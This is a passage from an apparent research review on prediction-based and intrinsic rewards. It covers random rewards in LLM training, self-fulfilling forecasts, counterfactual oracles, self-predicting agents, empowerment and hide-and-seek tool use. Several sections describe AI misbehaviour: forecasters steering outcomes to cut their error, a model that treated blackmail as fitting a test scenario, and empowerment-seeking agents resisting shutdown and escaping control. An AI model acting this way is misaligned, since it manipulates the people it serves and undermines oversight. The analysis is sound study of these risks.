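With both Qwen models, SIF did better than training on correct answers. Discarding answers at random or by length didn't reproduce its gains, so the comparisons seem to draw useful information from the model's confidence. But an answer that is confidently wrong at every level would still win every comparison. Between the middle and the end of one run, accuracy on the training questions fell by 4 points with SIF, compared with 44 with Intuitor. The more stable settings in He and colleagues' experiments also postponed collapse, so only much longer runs would show whether SIF prevents it.

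### Random rewards

The previous section described an agent that got better at household tasks when coin flips decided its rewards. The best-known case of improvement from random rewards is in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checks, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025.

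One explanation is clipping, a feature of PPO and GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 10% can rise only to 12%, while one with 90% can rise to 100%. Even with random rewards, this could favour habits the model already has, such as writing its reasoning as computer code, which helps Qwen. Critics reply that the effect is too small to explain the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Leaving out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box can change the starting score and therefore the apparent gain.

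Memorisation may also contribute. When shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make such a model more likely to retrieve stored answers. But other work found gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributed them to the models' initial strength.

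*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The prompt can apparently draw out useful behaviour that some of the random updates then reinforce.

A rise in a Qwen model's score on an old test is therefore weak evidence that its confidence predicted correctness well. Zuo and colleagues' results don't all have this problem, since using majority votes as rewards also raised Llama3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 from 48.6% to 63.7%. Training the same model on the same questions with random rewards would show how much of any gain comes from the votes.

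### Rewards checked against text, programs and proofs

A language model can learn from predictions that are checked against text it didn't write. He et al. describe reinforcement pre-training (RPT), which rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of a real document. As *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) notes, ordinary pretraining already amounts to rewarding the token that came next, but reinforcement learning makes it possible to also train the reasoning a model writes before it predicts that token.

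RLP, a related method, rewards that reasoning for the information it adds. If $c$ is the reasoning, $x_{<t}$ the document so far and $x_t$ the real next token, the gain is

$$r = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Reasoning that raises the probability of the real token from 1/8 to 1/2 receives a reward of 2 bits. If the reasoning instead makes the model certain of a different token, the reward is negative.

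Matching single tokens can be too strict when several wordings would do. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) picks places in a text where the model is uncertain and has it write a continuation of several tokens. The reward is the average similarity between the model's hidden states for its own continuation and those for the real one, so a near-synonym can earn partial credit. This reward relies on the model's own representations, but the target is still the real text.

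Real text shows what somebody wrote, which may be false. If most documents on a subject repeat a mistake, a model will score higher by predicting the mistake than by correcting it. For questions with a definite answer, a machine can often check correctness directly. It can run a program against tests, verify every step of a proof with a proof checker such as Lean, or detect a wrong integral with a few numerical evaluations. These checks are task rewards, and they are useful because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Their results also don't change when the model becomes more confident, though tests can miss cases and a valid proof may prove the wrong statement.

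He and colleagues tried to use the same difference in difficulty by having the model check its own solutions. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 25 + 3 × 7 = 46. The model proposed solutions and then judged whether each was correct. Using these judgements as the reward worked much better than using average log-probability. Around step 200 the judgements became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but they recovered while the true success rate continued to rise. An instruction-tuned model's success rate rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The method worked with either of two checking prompts for this model, but with only one of them for the base model.

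Under the definitions used here, this reward is self-checked because the model's judgement is also one of its outputs, though He and colleagues present it as an external reward. The method works when the model can check arithmetic more reliably than it can search for solutions. The same model would have nothing to check its answer against if it were asked whether picture 3 is on the workbench.

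## Can an agent trained only to predict come to steer what it predicts?

A model trained on its own confidence has no outside check on whether it is right. Scoring it on what happens next provides one, and if its forecasts don't affect what happens, it can do well only by describing the world correctly. But people act on forecasts, so a forecast can change what happens, and a forecaster could also reduce its error by making the world fit the forecast.

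Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI model's forecast of the chance that a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is below 50%, most customers leave their money in the bank, and a run follows 30% of the time. If it is above 50%, many customers rush to withdraw, and a run follows 98% of the time. Forecasts of 30% and 98% are therefore both accurate once published. A forecast with this property is called a fixed point.

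Let $p$ be the forecast and $q$ the probability of a run after publication. The expected squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)\,p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and it is zero for both 30% and 98%. The term $q(1-q)$ measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it equals 0.21 for the 30% forecast and 0.0196 for the 98% forecast. A model that published the forecast with the lowest expected error would therefore publish 98% and so help to cause the run.

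If low forecasts led to a run only 1% of the time, the model's best forecast would be 1%, with an expected error of 0.0099, and that forecast would keep customers calm. Like the surprise-avoiding agents described earlier, the model would favour predictable outcomes, whether they were good or bad.

The argument that an agent trained only to predict could learn to steer in practice assumes that its predictions affect the world, that some of them can come true because they were made, and that some of these self-fulfilling predictions are easier to get right than others. It also assumes that training favours the predictions with the lowest expected error, which is the most doubtful assumption. Self-fulfilling predictions make the argument easiest to follow, but an agent can also steer with an inaccurate prediction.

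### When forecasts change outcomes

A language model that learns from documents downloaded in advance can't change them through its predictions, but a forecast that people use can affect the outcome it predicts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the examples of inflation forecasts, which affect what consumers buy, and crime forecasts, which affect where police go.

Many forecasts make themselves less likely to come true. A collision warning works by preventing the collision. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, points out that it is often hard to tell in advance whether a forecast will make its outcome more or less likely. A teacher's warning of failure, for example, may discourage students or make them study.

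In some cases, no forecast can be accurate. In Hudson's example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One group of patients has a 90% chance of dying without this care and a 20% chance with it. A forecast of 70% or less is too low because the patients don't get the care, and a forecast above 70% is too high because they do. Ordinary training would keep moving the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A forecaster that minimised squared error would predict exactly 70%, denying these patients the care they need, because the expected error is 0.13 there and at least 0.41 for any higher forecast.

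If the probability of an outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one accurate forecast always exists. But a forecast can be accurate without having influenced anything. A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* gives the example of a correct forecast that the sun will rise, which is not a self-fulfilling prophecy because the sun would have risen anyway. Steering also doesn't require a self-fulfilling forecast. In the hospital case, no forecast is accurate, but the best-scoring one still brings about the more predictable outcome.

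### The best-scoring forecast may be wrong

Proper scoring rules, which are usually used to score forecasts, give the best expected score to an honest forecast. Squared error and the log-probability formula from the first section are proper. But this guarantee assumes that the forecast can't affect the outcome, which *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces to a paper from 1956.

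Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examine what happens without this assumption. They have their own bank example, in which a forecast of $p$ leads to a run with probability

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are each accurate if announced. The 90% forecast has an expected squared error of 0.09. If the forecaster instead announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run rises to 94.6% and the expected error falls to 0.054. Exaggerating adds a little error, but it removes more by making the outcome easier to predict.

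Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. Even when only one forecast would be accurate, a different one can score better. They also simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes, choosing the forecasts' effects on the world at random. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another.

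A different scoring rule can help with yes-or-no questions. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in one model of such questions. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a rule can bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as designers like, provided the designers know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect the outcome. But such a rule must penalize the same mistake vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point. Even when a rule works, the forecaster still has a reason to prefer one fixed point to another.

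### Does training look for the best-scoring forecast?

These results describe a forecaster that takes its own influence into account. Ordinary gradient training doesn't do this. It waits for the outcome, then adjusts the forecast towards what happened. With $S$ as the score and $y$ as the outcome, its average update follows the expression on the left:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim f(p)}\big[\nabla_p S(p,y)\big] \qquad\text{and not}\qquad \nabla_p\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim f(p)}\big[S(p,y)\big]$$

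The left-hand expression treats the outcome as given, while the right-hand one also includes the effect a different forecast would have had on it. Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that training with the left-hand expression tends towards accurate forecasts but doesn't select among them by score.

In the newspaper example, a forecast that starts at 40% moves to 30% and stays near there, since runs then happen 30% of the time. One that starts at 60% rises to 98%. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, forecasts that start below 60% move towards 10%, and those that start above it move towards 90%. Ordinary training can therefore still end in a panic, but this depends on the starting forecast, not on the lower error at 98%.

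A later note in the post *Predictors as Agents* withdraws its original argument that a powerful predictor would output whichever self-fulfilling prediction scored best. Suppose either of two predictions would come true if a model made it, and the model predicts A 70% of the time and B 30%. The data it learns from will then contain A and B in the same proportions, so training doesn't push the model to predict B more often, even if B is easier to predict in detail. The proportions may drift, much as habits did when agents in the house trained on each other's records.

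Reinforcement learning is different because the model tries out forecasts and training strengthens those that receive more reward. If the newspaper's model received a reward of 1 minus the squared error, a forecast of 30% would score 0.79 on average and a forecast of 98% would score 0.98. A policy gradient would then push the model towards 98% if it sometimes tried both. Several methods in the previous two sections do reward predictions in this way, but they use existing documents or observations the system had already recorded, so the prediction can't alter the answer. If the same training were applied to live, published forecasts, the model could learn to steer what it predicts.

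### Looking ahead

A model might also learn to plan ahead even if its training doesn't reward steering. Byrnes (2019), in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, imagines a system that must complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is..." and then receives journal articles about whichever material it names. If articles about pyrite are confusing and those about hematite are clear, a system that looks for the most coherent overall story might answer "hematite" because the articles that follow will be easier to predict.

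A commenter objected that this would be a mistake in reasoning. Suppose the system gives "pyrite" a probability of 60% and "hematite" 40%, and that 1,000 equally likely articles could follow "pyrite" but only 10 could follow "hematite". The most probable complete texts then start with "hematite", at 4% each, compared with 0.06% for each text that starts with "pyrite". But a model that picks each word according to its probability, as language models usually do, will produce "pyrite" 60% of the time. Byrnes agreed, but thought a system that used rough shortcuts to search for plausible stories could still make the mistake.

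Byrnes also imagines a system that predicts a plea for help because someone who reads it may respond by feeding the system nothing but zeros, which are easy to predict. The same commenter replied that gradient descent would discourage this, because the plea is a bad prediction and training would make it less likely without crediting it for the easy predictions that followed.

A model would need to represent the effect of its own output in order to plan to steer what it predicts. John_Maxwell's default expectation in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) is that a predictor would treat itself like any other object in the world, with no special knowledge of what it is about to predict. A commenter replied that training favours simple models, and that using the same machinery for making predictions and for predicting oneself is simpler. Neither argument shows what a particular network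 learns.

The title refers to *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, Abram Demski's short story about a forecasting system that interferes with the world although its designers only wanted accuracy. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* lists self-fulfilling answers and a push towards predictability among the problems in the story. In the discussion of John_Maxwell's post, Demski described how this could happen without planning. Suppose someone often asks the system what they will do next, and usually does it if they can. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the system learns the pattern, and its next predictions work even better as suggestions, until the person and the system settle into a routine that neither was aiming for.

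### Keeping forecasts hidden until they are scored

One response is to stop predictions from affecting the outcomes used in training. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) argues that supervised training eliminates both reward hacking and self-confirming predictions if only a secure automated system sees the output before scoring and the output does not influence the correct answer.

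A counterfactual oracle meets these conditions while remaining in use. After each forecast, a random draw decides whether to hide or publish it, and the model trains only on the hidden ones. Suppose the bank has a 30% chance of a run when nobody sees a forecast. A hidden forecast of 98% then has an expected squared error of 0.67, compared with 0.21 for a forecast of 30%. The model can't base its forecast on a draw that hasn't happened yet, so it learns to forecast 30% every time.

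The drawback is that the model predicts only what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. In the hospital, it would learn that these patients have a 90% chance of dying in that case. This helps doctors decide who needs care, but it doesn't predict what will happen after they read the forecast.

Dai later added a note about changing position on the claim. In the post's comments, Alex Turner objected that a physical system computes the score, so a sufficiently capable model might find a way to tamper with it. Dai replied that the precautions should at least make this much less likely than with reinforcement learning. Another commenter pointed out that hiding one forecast is not enough if several companies run such systems. Other companies' published forecasts would still influence the outcomes that each company's hidden forecasts predict, so the systems could learn from each other's effects.

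The discussion also raised a difficulty with training over many rounds. If an algorithm leaves a model unchanged whenever the model succeeds and gives it random new weights whenever it fails, each decision depends only on the current round. But over time, the models that last are those that keep succeeding, and one way to keep succeeding is to make later rounds easier.

### Experiments with hidden incentives

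*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether this kind of selection occurs. In one test, a model predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if the model predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other stopped varying at the next step. Predicting above 0.5 therefore increased the model's error on average at the current step but made the next step easier to predict.

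Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent kept to the intended solution. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often made the deliberately bad prediction. Learners that did so were more likely to be copied, because they had made their next task easier and so had lower errors when the learners were compared.

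Another test used a game that an agent played against its own previous move. Cooperating lost the agent half a point immediately and earned it one point at the next step. Krueger and colleagues set the training to count only immediate reward, so the agent should have learned never to cooperate. Population-based training again often produced agents that cooperated. So did Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, even without selection between learners. In three of five runs, the Q-learning agent continued to cooperate 80–90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last move tends to receive the reward for past cooperation just as it cooperates again, so Q-learning can wrongly credit that reward to the current move.

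Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. It reduced the unwanted behaviour to near normal levels in most versions of the two tests. Context swapping failed in a more complicated simulation of a news service, where a model predicted which articles users would click. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among models with more than 60% accuracy, it caused larger changes than ordinary training did at the same accuracy.

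The researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would change its users, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in real services. It does show that changing the training method can encourage steering even when the measure of success stays the same. Hudson notes that economic competition could have a similar effect. If a company ran copies of a forecaster in many towns and kept those with the lowest errors, it would keep the copies that had settled on announcing bank runs. Context swapping would not help there, because each forecast affects the outcome it is scored on as well as later ones.

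### Making forecasters compete

Another approach is to ask the forecaster what would happen under each available action and then choose one. The forecast for an action no longer has to account for its own effect on the decision. But the forecaster can still influence which action people choose, and so which forecast is scored.

Hudson illustrates the problem with an example from earlier work, in which one action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, people choose the better action, and its expected log score is −1 bit. If the forecaster claims that the better action has only a 20% chance, people choose the worse one, whose result is easier to predict. Its expected score is then −0.81 bits, which is higher than the score it gets by being honest.

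Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and subtract their scores. With two, the score for forecaster 1 is

$$S_1 = s(p_1, y) - s(p_2, y)$$

where $s$ is an ordinary proper score for the action that people chose. An easier outcome raises both forecasters' ordinary scores, so neither gains by steering people towards it. Suppose both give the false 20% forecast. If one switches to the honest 50%, and people choose the action with the most favourable forecast from either, they now choose the better action. The honest forecaster's ordinary score is −1 bit and the other's is −1.32, so honesty earns a lead of 0.32 bits.

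Hudson proves that when forecasters are in zero-sum competition, and there is a suitable rule for choosing between actions, people always get the action they prefer and an honest forecast for it. The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and forecasts for actions nobody takes may still be wrong. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those that create zero-sum competition can provide this guarantee.

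The experiments used an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Hudson deliberately set up ordinary training to reward steering by including in the gradient the effect of predictions on the decision. The resulting models became more accurate about the actions people chose but less accurate overall, and the decisions served people's preferences less well than under zero-sum training.

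Zero-sum training also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. A version that compared two slightly different predictions from the same network reduced it faster and further than removing the reward for steering did. This is promising, but the environment was small and Hudson had built in a way for the models to steer. The method also needs a decision to condition the forecasts on, so it suits a hospital choosing a treatment better than a bank whose customers each decide for themselves.

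### Agents that predict their own actions

So far the agent's predictions have affected other people's actions. An agent can also predict its own, and this has sometimes been taken as a way to do without a reward. In the best-developed theory, it isn't one. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, start from AIXI, an idealised agent that considers a very large class of possible environments and plans for the highest expected reward. Planning requires it to work out its best choice at every future step. Their alternative, Self-AIXI, learns to predict what it will do and chooses

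$$a = \arg\max_{a}\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $\xi$ is the agent's prediction of its environment and $\zeta$ is its prediction of its own later actions. $Q$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as predicted. Choosing the action with the highest $Q$ improves slightly on the predicted behaviour. The agent then observes its improved choice, updates its prediction of itself and can improve again. Predicting its own actions saves the agent from planning every step, but the reward still comes from outside and determines what counts as an improvement.

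Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's. The proof assumes, roughly, that the agent's shortfall from the best possible behaviour is not much larger after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. The card game from the section on imitation shows why the proof needs an assumption like this. An agent that expects to play at random later will prefer to start with a heart, and may never discover that it would have played well after a diamond. In small experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

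In a 2025 extension of the theory, the agent is part of the world it predicts, so it has to learn about itself as well as its surroundings. This matters most when it meets similar agents. If it is uncertain how it will act, its own choice can be evidence about what another agent running a similar program will choose. Two such agents can then cooperate where agents that treat their choices as independent would not. Ortega's imitator, by contrast, had to ignore its own choices as evidence because they gave no information about what the expert knew. The extended theory still describes reinforcement learning agents, so self-prediction again changes how they pursue reward but doesn't replace reward.

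### Can a goal be a kind of belief?

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a 2026 post, goes further by proposing that language models have no underlying reward or utility function. On this view, a model works out which situation best fits what it has read, then writes what fits that situation. The post defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the agent holds it. For example, believing "I will grab that glass of water" is an action if the belief reliably leads the agent to grab the glass.

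A goal is then a belief that the agent considers probable and whose truth depends on its actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal if the agent expects to drink. "The sun will rise" is not, because the agent's actions don't affect whether it happens. "I will freeze" is not a goal either if the agent thinks it unlikely.

The post's main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that often recognised a test scenario as artificial and behaved badly anyway. It was more likely to misbehave if it took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation than if it suspected a trap. In one case, it described the prompt as an AI safety test and wrote that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario". The post argues that a model with stable preferences would not change its choices so much depending on how it interpreted the setting, whereas a predictor would continue the story it thought it was in.

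The example doesn't rule out other explanations. An agent that cared about real people could also behave differently in a simulation, because it would expect nobody to get hurt. An agent trained to please its grader could behave badly if it thought the scenario was a puzzle that rewarded bad behavior, and behave well if it thought the scenario was a trap. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to vary what fits the story while keeping the apparent consequences and the grader's wishes the same.

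The definitions also have gaps, some of which the post acknowledges. "I will be hydrated" can make itself true in the same way as "I will grab that glass", so the simple definition doesn't separate actions from their results. An appendix tries to fix this by counting only the smallest set of beliefs through which the agent controls its behaviour. Long-term goals are harder to account for, since most future Olympic medallists didn't begin by expecting a medal. The definition would also wrongly count as a goal the drunkenness that Sun and Firestone's reluctant drinker expects.

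For long-term goals, the post suggests a built-in bias towards a belief such as "I will win an Olympic medal", strong enough that the agent's other beliefs and habits adapt to it. The post doesn't give a full mathematical model of how this would work. The bias would also need a source other than accuracy, which gives the agent no reason to prefer one self-fulfilling prediction over another. "I will grab the glass" and "I will leave the glass" can both make themselves true, as forecasts of 30% and 98% could at the bank.

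## What behaviour appears that nobody asked for?

Curious agents rewarded only for prediction error learned to keep long rallies going in two-player Pong. Emergent behaviour here means a regular pattern in what an agent does that its training signal does not specify. Whether a pattern is emergent therefore depends on the signal. For example, sitting in front of the screen in the house is emergent if the designers reward surprise, but not if they reward each look at the screen. The definition covers useful, harmful and pointless behaviour, so it includes most reward hacking.

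### Comparing agents with human players

Matusch and colleagues recorded agents trained in several ways, then calculated how each recording scored on three intrinsic objectives: input entropy, information gain and empowerment. This is a quicker way to compare objectives than training an agent on each one and watching what it does.

Seven agents played Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge for 100 million frames per game. One did nothing, one acted at random and one trained on the game's score. Two used inverse-dynamics curiosity, one with the score and one without, and two used random network distillation in the same way. All except the two inverse-dynamics agents also spent 12 million frames each in a version of Minecraft where the task is to chop wood. This made 26 pairs of agent and environment and about 2.1 billion steps.

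To compare the agents with people, the researchers shrank every image to 8 × 8 pixels in four shades of grey, so that very similar scenes usually counted as the same image. They then measured the overlap between the set $A$ of distinct images the agent saw and the set $H$ that human players saw:

$$S = \frac{|A \cap H|}{|A \cup H|}$$

Across the 26 pairs, two of the three intrinsic objectives tracked this overlap better than the score did:

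| Measure | Correlation with similarity to human play | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Matusch and colleagues recommend intrinsic objectives over task rewards for designers who want agents that behave like human players. They judge this similarity only by whether the agent saw the same images as the players. In the house, an agent that spent 98% of its time at the screen could get a perfect score as long as it also saw the workbench and both kitchen views, although people made only 10% of their visits to the screen. The measure leaves out what the players did and why, so it provides no evidence about human values.

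The correlations also owe a lot to the agent that did nothing. It came last on every measure, which makes all the measures seem to agree with each other. Recalculating from the published values without that agent gives roughly the following correlations with human similarity:

| Game | Input entropy, all agents | Input entropy, idle agent left out | Task reward, all agents | Task reward, idle agent left out |
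|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Seaquest | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

Input entropy keeps its lead in two games and loses it completely in the third. With only six agents per game, none of these figures is precise, but they make the 0.89 look much less like a general law. (The published Minecraft values are too coarsely rounded for the same calculation.)

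The result for information gain also depended on the formula. When Matusch and colleagues based information gain on how often each transition occurred, its correlation with human similarity was −0.36. The figure of 0.79 comes from counting each distinct transition once, which they justify by pointing out that the games are nearly deterministic, so the agent learns little from seeing the same transition twice. A check with a different measure of similarity supports their ranking, since the correlation for input entropy fell only to 0.77, while the one for task reward fell to 0.26.

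The researchers calculated the objectives afterwards, so the results don't show what an agent would do if it trained on those objectives. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest input entropy, probably because moving the camera produces many different images. An agent trained to maximise input entropy might learn to spin on the spot.

A later experiment gives some support to this worry. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let adults and children play Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without telling them what to aim for. They compared the players with agents trained on a reward based on entropy, one based on information gain, or one designed for the game. The agent with the entropy reward scored lower on measured entropy than the other trained agents. Adults explored better than the agents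 with the entropy and information-gain rewards, and the agent with the designed reward also beat those agents on most scores.

Human players who made more progress had higher entropy and empowerment, but not higher information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions have no effect. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, so seeing new things may be a better guide early in exploration and control may be a better guide later.

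### Measuring influence

Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry into what it observes next. If $A$ is the action and $S'$ the next observation, the empowerment of a situation $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} \big[ H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) \big]$$

The first entropy measures how varied the next observation could be. The second measures how much of that variety would remain if the action were known, so the difference is the part the agent controls. The maximum is taken over every possible way $p(a)$ of choosing actions, so empowerment describes what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that when each action has only one possible result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different results.

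In the house, the agent can go to any of four places and tell from the view where it is, so its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits everywhere. The random pictures on the screen add nothing because the agent doesn't choose them. If a remote control beside the screen had a button for each of the eight pictures, the agent could bring about 11 results from there (the eight pictures and the three other places), which gives $\log_2 11 \approx 3.46$ bits. If the cupboard door locked behind the agent permanently, its empowerment inside would be zero. An agent that maximised empowerment would avoid the cupboard and stay by the remote control, without needing to press any of the buttons.

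The calculation works the same way over several steps. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe a 10 × 10 maze in which empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, depending on the agent's position. This means the agent can reach about 11 cells from the worst position and 46 from the best. They see empowerment as a complement to curiosity, because it identifies good places to be once the agent knows how its surroundings work, but gives it no reason to find out.

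Matusch and colleagues measured the options that agents used, which can differ greatly from the options they had. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If it picks actions at random, they carry only about 0.08 bits of information, but its empowerment is 1 bit because it could choose between two results. A high score on Matusch and colleagues' measure is also not a sign of skill. In Breakout, the random agent scored highest because almost every action moves the paddle.

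### Is influence the same as power?

Salge and colleagues introduce empowerment by asking whether the reader would rather be rich or poor, imprisoned or free. They say the measure can cover money in a bank account and social status in a group of chimpanzees. They also equate zero empowerment with death, so an agent that maximises empowerment will try to stay alive. An agent that people can switch off would also try to stay on, because once it is off, everything it might do has the same result. People who can overrule the agent make the results of its actions less certain, which also lowers its empowerment. A capable agent trained this way would therefore have reasons to gather resources and escape control, even if it had no further goal.

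However, the formula ignores how important an agent's influence is. Choosing between eight pictures on a screen gets the same score as choosing between eight governments. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that an agent may therefore stay in a small area that offers many states to switch between. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out that influence the agent can't observe adds nothing to the score. Power in the ordinary sense also usually involves other people, but an agent can gain options without taking any from others, for instance by learning to open a door.

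Which side is right depends largely on how far ahead the agent looks and how much it can observe. A bank balance changes almost nothing an agent sees over a single step, but over a year it makes many outcomes possible, as does having people who follow instructions. An agent with a short horizon and a narrow view will probably settle for the remote control, while one with a long horizon and a wide view would have reason to seek what people normally call power. The correlations with human play don't bear on this question, because Matusch and colleagues and Lidayan and colleagues both measured empowerment over one step and trained no agents on it.

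### Tools from a game of hide-and-seek

Emergent behaviour can also appear without an intrinsic objective. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) used an ordinary task reward that specified almost nothing of what the agents learned. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, hiders received 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but received no reward for doing so. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored.

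At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the shelter walls. The hiders needed only 10 million more games to learn to respond by moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building.

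The researchers expected no new strategies after this, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, using the ramp to climb onto the box, and riding the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could hold on to it and move both. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter. Riding boxes exploited an oversight in the simulation, but it isn't reward hacking, since the seekers did find the hiders.

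Each new strategy gave the other team a harder problem to solve. Curiosity gave weaker results in the same kind of environment. Baker and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching rarely visited states, and these agents moved the boxes most when the description of a state contained only the boxes' positions. They moved the boxes much less when it also included rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe. An agent can reach a new state by turning slightly, so designers had to decide which kinds of novelty to reward. Random network distillation did slightly better with the full description.

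Moving boxes is a rough measure of skill, so Baker and colleagues also tested the hide-and-seek networks on five new tasks. They did slightly better than untrained and curiosity-trained networks on three: remembering a starting point, locking boxes in an unknown order and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained networks at counting hidden objects. They learned to build a shelter around a cylinder a little more slowly than untrained networks, even though they had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games. Competition had produced behaviour that looks like construction, but much of the skill seems to have been tied to the game.

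### Help from prediction error

From about 14 months, infants help strangers get things they have dropped or can't reach, without being asked or rewarded. Baraglia, Nagai and Asada proposed in *Prediction Error Minimization for Emergence of Altruistic Behavior* (2014) that the motive might be to reduce prediction error. An infant who sees somebody reach for a ball expects the person to grasp it, and if the person fails, the infant can make the prediction come true by helping.

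They tested the idea with a program that watched sequences of actions, such as taking a ball from a table and putting it in a box, and recorded which step usually followed which. If the next step was late, the program calculated

$$E = P\,\big(1 - e^{-n}\big)\big(1 - e^{-(t - T)}\big)$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the predicted step, $n$ is how many times the program has seen it, $T$ is how long the current step usually lasts and $t$ is how long it has lasted. When $E$ rose above 0.6, the program carried out the predicted step itself. Suppose the program gives a step a probability of 90% and has seen it four times. One second after the step is due, $E$ is 0.56, and after two seconds it is 0.76, so the program acts.

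After seeing 14 sequences four times each, the program acted on 55% of the failed actions it was shown and helped in 19%. With the least experience, four sequences seen once each, it acted on 10% and helped in 0%. When it acted without helping, this was usually because the step it predicted wasn't the useful one. For example, when a person can't reach a ball, the program predicts that the ball will be picked up, but the person needs somebody to pass it.

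Nagai (2019), in *Predictive learning*, describes a robot built on the same principle. When a person reached for a toy car and couldn't get to it, the robot pushed the car for them. Nagai writes that such behaviour looks like help but isn't intended as help, and illustrates this with a person trying to pull the car towards themselves. The robot would pull it towards its own body instead, because it can't take another person's point of view.

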